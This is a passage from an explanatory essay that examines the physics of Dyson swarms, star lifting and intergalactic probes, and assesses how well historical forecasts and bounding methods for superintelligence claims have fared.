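A full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would therefore destroy itself within about a year of losing its steering. Fragments from each crash would hit other collectors until only dust remained. Even if the orbits did not cross at first, the gravity of planets such as Jupiter would make them cross within a few million years. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, do not regard collisions as a major difficulty, because the collectors would have plenty of energy for steering. That is reasonable for a maintained swarm, and Lacki's result mainly concerns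 abandoned ones.

Very light reflectors might not need to orbit. Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, and at about 1.5 grams per square metre the push on a reflector balances the Sun's gravity. Both forces weaken with distance at the same rate, so nothing brings a single reflector back if it starts to drift. But *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) shows that a dense cloud of reflectors could steady itself. Reflectors near the Sun would shade those further out, so the push of the light would weaken faster than gravity. Light would then push a reflector that drifted inwards back out, and gravity would pull one that drifted outwards back in. The model is idealised, and scattered light could upset the balance. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) calls the idea elegant but warns that reflectors could lose their balance as their surfaces wore out.

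### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg would make the collectors out of Mercury. If half the planet's mass went into a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square metre of collector could weigh 3.9 kilograms, as much as a square metre of iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

Taking a planet apart means lifting all its material away against its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density with mass M and radius R, the energy needed is

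3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms and a radius of 2.44 million metres, which gives about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much in roughly 80 minutes. But the builders could not use the Sun's whole output until they had finished the swarm, and for that they would need the material from Mercury.

Armstrong and Sandberg therefore start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power and that a tenth of this power lifts material into space. They also assume that it takes five years to turn the material into collectors and place them in orbit, where they supply power for lifting more. On these figures, each square kilometre of collectors could lift enough material in five years to make about 670 more. Six such rounds would surround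 the Sun. Their own calculation gives 31 years, with most of the material leaving Mercury in the last four.

How long the project would take depends heavily on how fast the factories work. If each round took 50 years instead of five, it would take more than two centuries. The factories would also have to multiply about as fast as the collectors.

Heat could delay the work much more. If the machinery on Mercury wasted a tenth as much energy as it spent on lifting, it would produce 1.8 × 10²⁹ joules of heat. Mercury's whole surface, red-hot at 1,000 kelvin, would take about 1,300 years to radiate that much. Builders could shorten this by refining the material in space, adding huge radiators, or launching the rock while it was hot to carry heat away. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling Mercury's core, but they don't calculate how long it would take. Their 31-year calculation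 shows that the energy supply could grow fast enough, but it is not a reliable estimate of how long the work would take.

### Mining a star and computing with its power

The Sun will fuse only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a red giant. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a proposal called star lifting, in which a civilisation would pull hydrogen out of a star and fuse it in a reactor that captured nearly all the energy. Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface out of its gravity takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, while fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, over 3,000 times as much.

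Taking the Sun apart would still be slow. With perfect efficiency, its entire present output could lift an Earth's mass of gas about every 95 years, and 1% of the Sun in roughly 300,000 years. Power from fusing the gas could speed this up, but experimental fusion reactors use rare, heavy forms of hydrogen because the ordinary kind fuses far too slowly. The lifting would also probably need magnetic fields or beams, because no known material stays solid at the temperature of the Sun's surface.

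A star could also power an enormous computer, sometimes called a Matrioshka brain. The Sun's output could run about 2 × 10²⁵ minds if each used 20 watts, as a human brain does. If the computer formed a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, its surface would have to be at about 630 kelvin to radiate all that heat, which is far too hot for ordinary chips. To run at room temperature, the sphere would need about 20 times the area, which would put it at 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Light would take almost half an hour to cross it. A mind thinking 10,000 times faster than a person would experience that delay as more than six months, so the computer would probably work more like a civilisation of separate minds that exchange messages slowly than like a single mind.

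### Probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg mainly ask whether a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could send probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a replicator that could copy itself and build whatever else its makers wanted, including another swarm. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They note that an acorn can weigh one gram and grows into a large tree that makes more acorns.

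A launcher near the Sun would provide the speed, so the probe would need fuel only for braking. A rocket that starts with mass M and burns down to mass m can remove a speed of

v = c × tanh((u/c) × ln(M/m))

where c is the speed of light and u is the effective speed of the exhaust. The starting mass rises steeply with v. A fusion rocket needs about 14 tonnes to stop 30 grams from 80% of light speed, but more than a billion tonnes to stop it from 99%. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore give each kind of rocket a different speed:

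| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe's launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time for the swarm to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times include spare probes, because some would hit dust. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each probe can survive smaller impacts and can fold up to an area of one square centimetre. If dangerous specks are scattered at random, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is about

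e<sup>dAρ</sup>

where d is the distance, A is the probe's area and ρ is the number of dangerous specks in each unit of volume. For the furthest galaxies this gives about 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, it would be about 7 × 10¹⁴.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency their weakest assumptions. They assume that a fission rocket can extract 90% of the available energy in its uranium, although present reactor designs reach just over 50%. At 50%, the probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes instead of 35. They also accept that dust inside the Milky Way might prevent launches straight from the Sun, in which case the probes would first need a base outside the galaxy.

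The six hours in the paper's title is only the time needed to collect the energy. The probes would also need a launcher. Even accelerating at a million times Earth's gravity, a probe would need about six million kilometres to reach 80% of light speed, which is 16 times the distance to the Moon. A laser or particle beam could push it over that distance without a barrel, but nobody has launched anything at close to that speed.

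Their result is much less sensitive to the size of the replicator. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, like one Freitas designed in 1980, supplying the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journeys.

### The galaxies nobody can reach

Most galaxies are permanently out of reach because the universe is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. A probe sent to a sufficiently distant galaxy would never arrive, because the remaining distance would grow faster than the probe could cross it.

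Recent measurements of the expansion imply that light leaving the Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.7 billion light-years away. The visible universe extends to about 46.5 billion light-years. If galaxies are spread evenly, the share still within reach of light is

(16.7 / 46.5)³ ≈ 4.6%

Armstrong and Sandberg's slightly older figures for the expansion would put the share of galaxies reachable at light speed at about 3.4%. They calculate that probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach 4.1 billion of the 170 billion bright galaxies, or 2.4%. If present theories of gravity and the expansion are right, a superintelligence could not reach galaxies that light can't, and every delay in launching would put more galaxies out of reach.

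### Would the machines keep working?

At half the speed of light, a probe would take about five million years to reach Andromeda. The Voyager spacecraft have worked for more than 45 years, but that doesn't show that a probe could last five million. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that interstellar probes would already have to stay inert for very long periods, and that a longer flight mostly means a longer wait. But radiation damage builds up during the wait, and the probe would need a way to repair it.

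Lacki observes that the Earth's biosphere has lasted for billions of years because living things replicate. This is a good reason to think that a growing network of colonies could last, since new copies could replace those that failed. The argument applies less well to a single probe in flight, which has nothing to make copies from.

Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator depends on two broad assumptions, that people can eventually reproduce anything nature does and that machines can do any task that can be done. An acorn is a natural replicator, but it supports the first assumption only in part, because it grows in soil, water and air that other organisms have helped to prepare. In 1980 NASA published a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, but nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

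### Why has nobody else done it?

If one civilisation could settle so many galaxies, it is puzzling that none appears to have reached ours. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. They doubt that every civilisation would stay at home, because one dissenting group with enough energy could launch the probes. They accept that some unknown limit on automation or reliability might make such journeys impossible, but that limit would have to stop every species that tried.

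Another explanation is that there was nobody to try. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord later argued that scientists know so little about how life and intelligence begin that people could easily be alone in the visible universe. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that humanity is early and that most civilisations have yet to appear. In either case, the empty sky would be weak evidence about what technology can do. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes a more mundane explanation, in which the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations but none has the technology, or the desire, for engineering on this scale. If they lack the technology, that would count against all four projects.

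Astronomers can look for Dyson swarms because collectors warmed by a star would give off infrared light. Project Hephaistos checked about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and in 2024 reported seven candidates, all small, dim stars that seemed to give off more infrared than expected. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the extra light came from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. The earlier telescope's images had been too blurred to separate the galaxies from the stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that such galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates.

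Better searches are possible. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) calculates that the Webb telescope could detect complete spheres around white dwarfs and red dwarfs within about 300 light-years. The spheres' light should have a smooth spectrum, without the marks that minerals leave in light from natural dust. The Hephaistos search covered only about one in 50,000 of the Milky Way's stars, and even among those it could have missed a swarm that caught a small part of its star's light.

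## How do careful writers bound such speculation, and how well has that worked?

Astronomers have not found a Dyson swarm, so the case that anyone could build one depends on calculation, as do most large claims about superintelligence. The most careful writers look for bounds instead of guessing what a superintelligence would invent. A bound can be a machine that known physics clearly allows, or a limit that no machine could pass.

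### Designs that nobody can build yet

In 1903, months before the Wright brothers' first flight, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing how a rocket could leave the Earth. If no other force acts on it, a rocket that starts with mass M and burns down to mass m gains a speed of

u × ln(M/m)

where u is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air. Gunpowder exhaust travels at roughly one kilometre a second, so a gunpowder rocket would need to weigh some 12,000 tonnes at launch for every tonne that reached orbit. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives about 4.4 kilometres a second, which cuts the launch weight to 8.5 tonnes. Tsiolkovsky proposed liquid hydrogen and oxygen as fuel. He had no pumps or engine that could burn them, and the first satellite went up 54 years later.

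Drexler uses the term exploratory engineering for work that applies only established science, with generous safety margins, to analyse devices that nobody can yet build. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* quotes a definition from Armstrong and Sandberg, who limit it to techniques that "could plausibly be reached in the future by human scientists". If such an analysis is right, it gives a lower bound on what technology can do, and the true limit may be far higher.

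Bounds based on early designs can be very conservative. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on If Anyone Builds It that Drexler based his 1992 computer designs on moving diamond rods because rods were easier to analyse than electronics. Four years later, he and Ralph Merkle studied a less cautious design and calculated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. Drexler's rough sketch of a robot arm needed millions of atoms, but a later design that specified every atom needed only 2,596.

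Safety margins protect against some mistakes but not others. Freitas calculated that the shell of his artificial blood cell could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, then planned to fill it to only 1,000. The shell would still hold if he had overestimated its strength a hundredfold, but the margin wouldn't help if the immune system attacked the cell or if nobody could make one of its pumps.

An assumption that is cautious when estimating a technology's usefulness can understate its danger. In his study of replicators that live on air and sunlight, Freitas assumed that most of each machine's weight would be shielding against radiation. Extra weight slows copying, so this is a cautious assumption for someone who hopes to use replicators. But Freitas was asking how quickly they could consume the biosphere, and he took his answer as the fastest possible. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the assumption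 about shielding was false, so his figure was not a safe limit.

Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in this way before anyone builds them, so that governments could see which branches are dangerous. One objection is that the technologies nobody has foreseen are probably the ones least connected to present knowledge. He replies that people have often called a technical task impossible shortly before someone did it. That is a good reason to distrust pessimists, but it doesn't show that anyone could map technologies in advance.

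### Examples from nature and proofs of impossibility

An example from nature already works, so a writer who relies on it doesn't risk overlooking a necessary component. It also gives a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution often produces poor designs. In human eyes, for example, the nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole that causes a blind spot. Octopus eyes have the nerves behind those cells, so they have no blind spot.

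The method fails when the natural example depends on conditions that people can't copy. Stars show that nuclear fusion can release energy for billions of years, but they hold their fuel together with their own enormous weight. In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician von Neumann (1955) suspected that nature's way of running nuclear reactions needs a site at least as big as a star, so people would have to do much better than nature.

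Proofs of impossibility limit what technology can do, but only where their assumptions hold. The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example in his 1959 lecture *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960). Electron microscopes could then resolve details of about 10 ångströms, several times the width of an atom, and a theorem seemed to show that their lenses could not get much better. The theorem was correct, but Feynman pointed out that it covered only steady fields with the same shape all the way round the axis, and he asked why a lens had to have that symmetry. In the 1990s, researchers in Germany corrected the blur by adding lenses without that symmetry, and the best microscopes now resolve about half an ångström.

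Other physical limits need the same care. The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, not to all computing. Chaos limits long forecasts more than it limits someone who can keep measuring a system and correcting it.

### Assuming less

Another way to test a conclusion is to weaken a doubtful premise and see whether the conclusion survives. Bostrom does this in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people now alive and assumes that without superintelligence they would live another 40 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, and survivors can expect L more years, launching raises average life expectancy when

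(1 − x) × L > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97% with his figure of 1,400 years. But that figure assumes a complete cure for aging, so he also tries 60 years, a gain of only 20 years. The risk must then be below 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, so that each year counted double, the limit would rise to 67%.

So someone who puts the risk at 10% would still gain from a launch, even if aging remained untreated. But Bostrom also says that his conclusion holds on very pessimistic assumptions about the risk, and that claim does depend on rejuvenation. At a risk of 50%, people could expect to live an average of 700 more years with rejuvenation but 30 without it, which is less than they can expect now.

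Turning the formula round shows how much medicine would have to achieve at each level of risk:

| Chance that the launch kills everyone | Average remaining years survivors would need |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 90% | 400 |
| 97% | about 1,330 |

The test's value depends on which premises it weakens. The whole table compares an immediate launch with never launching, and it gives no weight to people not yet born. Lowering the life expectancy does not test either assumption.

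### Would everything possible eventually happen?

Bostrom has also proposed a much broader hypothesis. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the view that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, if scientific and technological work does not stop. Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for the state of having nearly all of these capabilities.

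The conjecture is useful for sorting out disagreements. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom asks people who doubt a technology whether they think it is impossible or just slow to arrive, and whether they would still doubt it if the deadline were 200 years, or 10,000. Many people who scoff at a cure for aging probably doubt only that it will come soon. But because the conjecture has no deadline, no delay can refute it. It also doesn't help with open claims such as the lossless extension cord, because nobody knows whether physics allows one.

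The physicist David Deutsch defends a related principle in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. He argues that if some change remained out of reach however much people learned, that would be a regularity in nature, and whatever explained it would be a law forbidding the change.

This is a reasonable argument against mysterious barriers. The usual objection is that it leaves out what resources it would take to find the knowledge, how long that would take and who would do it. Imagine a lock with 256 switches that opens for only one combination, gives no clues and cannot be forced. Someone who knew the combination could open it in a few minutes, so Deutsch's principle holds. But there are about 10⁷⁷ combinations. Even if each attempt erased only one bit and used the least energy physically required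 to do so (the Landauer limit), the Sun's entire output for ten billion years would be enough to try only about one in three trillion of them.

Most research is easier than opening this lock, because a partly correct answer usually works a little. A drug that almost fits its target may still weakly block it, and chemists can improve it from there. The lock example shows only that physics can allow a solution that nobody finds. Deutsch's principle applies equally to human researchers and machines, so it gives no reason to think a superintelligence would succeed where people could not.

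Amodei bases his forecast for medicine on what human biologists would achieve unaided in the next 50 to 100 years. This ties the forecast to a known kind of progress and keeps him from listing everything physics allows. But it depends on two uncertain estimates, of what biologists would achieve in that time and of how much AI could speed them up. Even if cancer deaths fell ten times as fast as they do now, a 95% decline would take about 15 years, and he expects it within ten.

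The method can also lead people to overlook waiting time, because a study that follows the same people for 40 years fits in a human century but not in a decade. Anyone using Amodei's question has to check which of the century's discoveries would depend on such studies, and whether something quicker could replace them.

### How the forecasts turned out

Feynman's lecture is the best-known success. He estimated that the world's libraries held 24 million different books, containing about 10¹⁵ bits of information. He allowed about 100 atoms for each bit, to protect it from stray movements of atoms, or 10¹⁷ atoms in all. A cube of that many atoms would measure about 460,000 atoms, or about an eighth of a millimetre, along each edge, which is the size of a barely visible speck of dust.

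No product on sale comes close to this density. A two-terabyte memory card holds 17.6 trillion bits, about 1/57 of Feynman's total. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the card's storage element as 0.6 millimetres per side, which would make it about 6,000 times less dense than Feynman's cube. That size looks far too small, because memory chips fill much of a card measuring 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres. Averaged over the whole card, the density is between four and five million times lower than Feynman's. The figure for the chips alone lies between the two.

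Feynman said he was describing what physical law allows, without discussing how to achieve it, so his claim is not a failed prediction. He also knew that such dense storage was possible, because DNA uses about 50 atoms per bit. In 2012 researchers at IBM stored a bit in 12 iron atoms on a very cold surface, which suggests that his allowance of 100 atoms per bit was cautious.

He was worse at predicting timing. He imagined telling his librarian that in ten years a single library card could hold all 120,000 of her books. By his estimate of the information in a book, they would take up about 625 gigabytes, and memory cards of that capacity became common only around 2019. He also offered a prize for shrinking a page of print 25,000 times, which Tom Newman, a Stanford student, won in 1985.

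Von Neumann had at least as much reason to be confident, because he had helped produce the first computer weather forecasts. He wrote in 1955 that scientists were rapidly approaching the knowledge needed to predict the effects of intervening in the atmosphere, and he expected intervention to begin within a few decades. He thought people might weaken hurricanes and winter cold spells, or melt ice by covering it with a thin dark layer, for roughly the cost of building a railway system.

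By the early 1970s the United States government was spending more than $20 million a year on research into changing the weather, according to the American Institute of Physics. Field trials never produced convincing results, and the government cut the budget sharply between 1972 and 1975. It had also tried to turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud by seeding the clouds above them, and that failed too.

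Some of von Neumann's physics was sound. He warned that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already be warming the planet, and he recognised that volcanic dust high in the air cools it, which is the basis of today's best-supported proposal for controlling the climate. He named detailed prediction as the main difficulty but wrongly assumed that it was nearly solved. Within a decade Lorenz showed that very simple equations for moving air could be chaotic, and people still cannot steer storms seventy years after von Neumann wrote.

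Drexler's first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), has a mixed record. He expected engineers to work toward molecular machines by designing new proteins, and argued that this would be easier than predicting how natural proteins fold, because designers can choose chains that fold reliably. Design did come first. David Baker's laboratory made a protein with a fold unknown in nature in 2003, well before AlphaFold could predict the structures of most natural proteins. Drexler also devoted a chapter to linked electronic documents, three years before Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web. But the book is mainly about assemblers that build almost anything atom by atom, and forty years later nobody has made one.

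In these four cases, the calculations of what physics allows have held up better than the expectations about when people would achieve it. Feynman and Tsiolkovsky needed only a few quantities they could measure or estimate. Von Neumann's forecast depended on an unsolved scientific problem.

### Which forecasts do people remember?

Four famous cases are a poor sample. Few scientists cited Feynman's lecture in its first twenty years, and it became famous only after others had begun working on very small machines. If that field had failed, hardly anyone would now check his arithmetic. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, who is less often mentioned, used ordinary engineering in 1974 to design large space colonies, and he gave 1988 as the earliest date for one with 10,000 inhabitants. His basic physics was also sound, but nobody has built a colony.

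Lists of mistaken sceptics have the same fault. Nobody compiles similar lists of sceptics who were right, such as the members of the French Academy of Sciences who decided in 1775 to stop examining perpetual motion machines. Ćirković mentions the philosopher Auguste Comte, who said people would never learn what distant stars are made of, Orville Wright, who said no flying machine would get from New York to Paris, and von Neumann, who concluded in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. In the version of that remark people usually quote, von Neumann also warned that such statements tend to sound silly five years later.

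Ćirković also cites Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This fits Feynman's library card well. But supporters can use it to excuse almost any failed forecast by saying that the long run has not arrived.

Published forecasts can be skewed by who chooses to write them. Bostrom noted in 2009 that the few scholars who had studied threats to human survival gave alarming estimates. The astronomer Martin Rees, for example, put the odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than even. Bostrom suggested that people who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it. The same could be true of people who expect superintelligence to cure all diseases.

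A fairer test would score every forecast in a large set written before anyone knew the outcomes. Von Neumann's essay allows a very small version of this test. He was right about automation and better communications, and wrong about weather control. He also thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that industry would learn to change one element into another on a large scale, but neither has happened.

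### What critics say about the methods

Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, describes how the "god scenario", in which a superintelligence arrives suddenly and has complete power over humanity, came to dominate his thinking. He would have put its probability well below 50%, yet he kept returning to it, and slower or more divided futures felt unreal. He attributes this partly to the scenario's appeal as science fiction and partly to the high value he places on intelligence. He overcame it by working through other possibilities in detail, such as several countries gaining advanced AI at about the same time and keeping control of it.

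He doesn't claim the scenario is false, and he has no evidence that it has led researchers to bad decisions. One reader replied that most people working on the dangers of AI don't believe the extreme version, and that many of the alternatives are dangerous too. The discussion also covered whether a superintelligence would have ideas people could never grasp. Wulfsohn thinks people may be able to understand anything given enough time, in which case a superintelligence's advantage would be mostly speed and memory. A reader doubted that human brains are near the limit, since people with nearly identical brains differ so much in ability. Both could be right, because a much better thinker might still reach only conclusions people could eventually follow.

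Wulfsohn's experience is only one case, but it suggests a weakness in these methods. A bound shows that something is possible, but a reader who has spent an hour on a detailed design may come away thinking it is likely. Drexler's gears are a good example, because a precise drawing of 3,500 atoms looks much closer to a finished machine than it is.

Barnett and colleagues complain that nobody can test claims about unnamed future technology. There is a parallel in the philosophy of religion, where some philosophers argue that apparently pointless suffering is not evidence against God, because people could not expect to understand God's reasons. The argument that a superintelligence could succeed by methods beyond our understanding is much the same. But the obstacles it would face might be beyond our understanding too, so our ignorance alone is no reason to expect it to succeed.

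Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers need only one working method, and a thousand failed designs do not rule it out. They think predictions of new technology have tended to come true when the task is concrete, the method is left open and physics is known to permit the result. These conditions make a claim easier to test. "Something will carry a hundred times as much oxygen as blood" names no device, but anyone can check it against the strength of materials and the behaviour of compressed gas. There is much less to check in "Something will defeat us". The condition about physics is the hardest to meet, because nobody knows whether physics permits many of the claimed results.

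Critics also point out that many of the promises come from companies that sell AI. This commercial interest matters much more when outsiders can't check the claim. Anyone can repeat Feynman's count of atoms, so it wouldn't matter if he had stood to profit from it, but outsiders have no comparable way to check a chief executive's date for the end of cancer, especially if it depends on systems that only the company has seen. The commercial interest is a good reason to want support from people with no financial stake in the prediction, though it doesn't make the date wrong.

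Such interests are not new, and they need not involve money. When von Neumann wrote that energy might become free, he was serving on the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for developing nuclear power in the United States. A computer he had created was also being used to study the weather. So two of his worst forecasts were about fields in which he had a stake, though he also knew those fields better than almost anyone.
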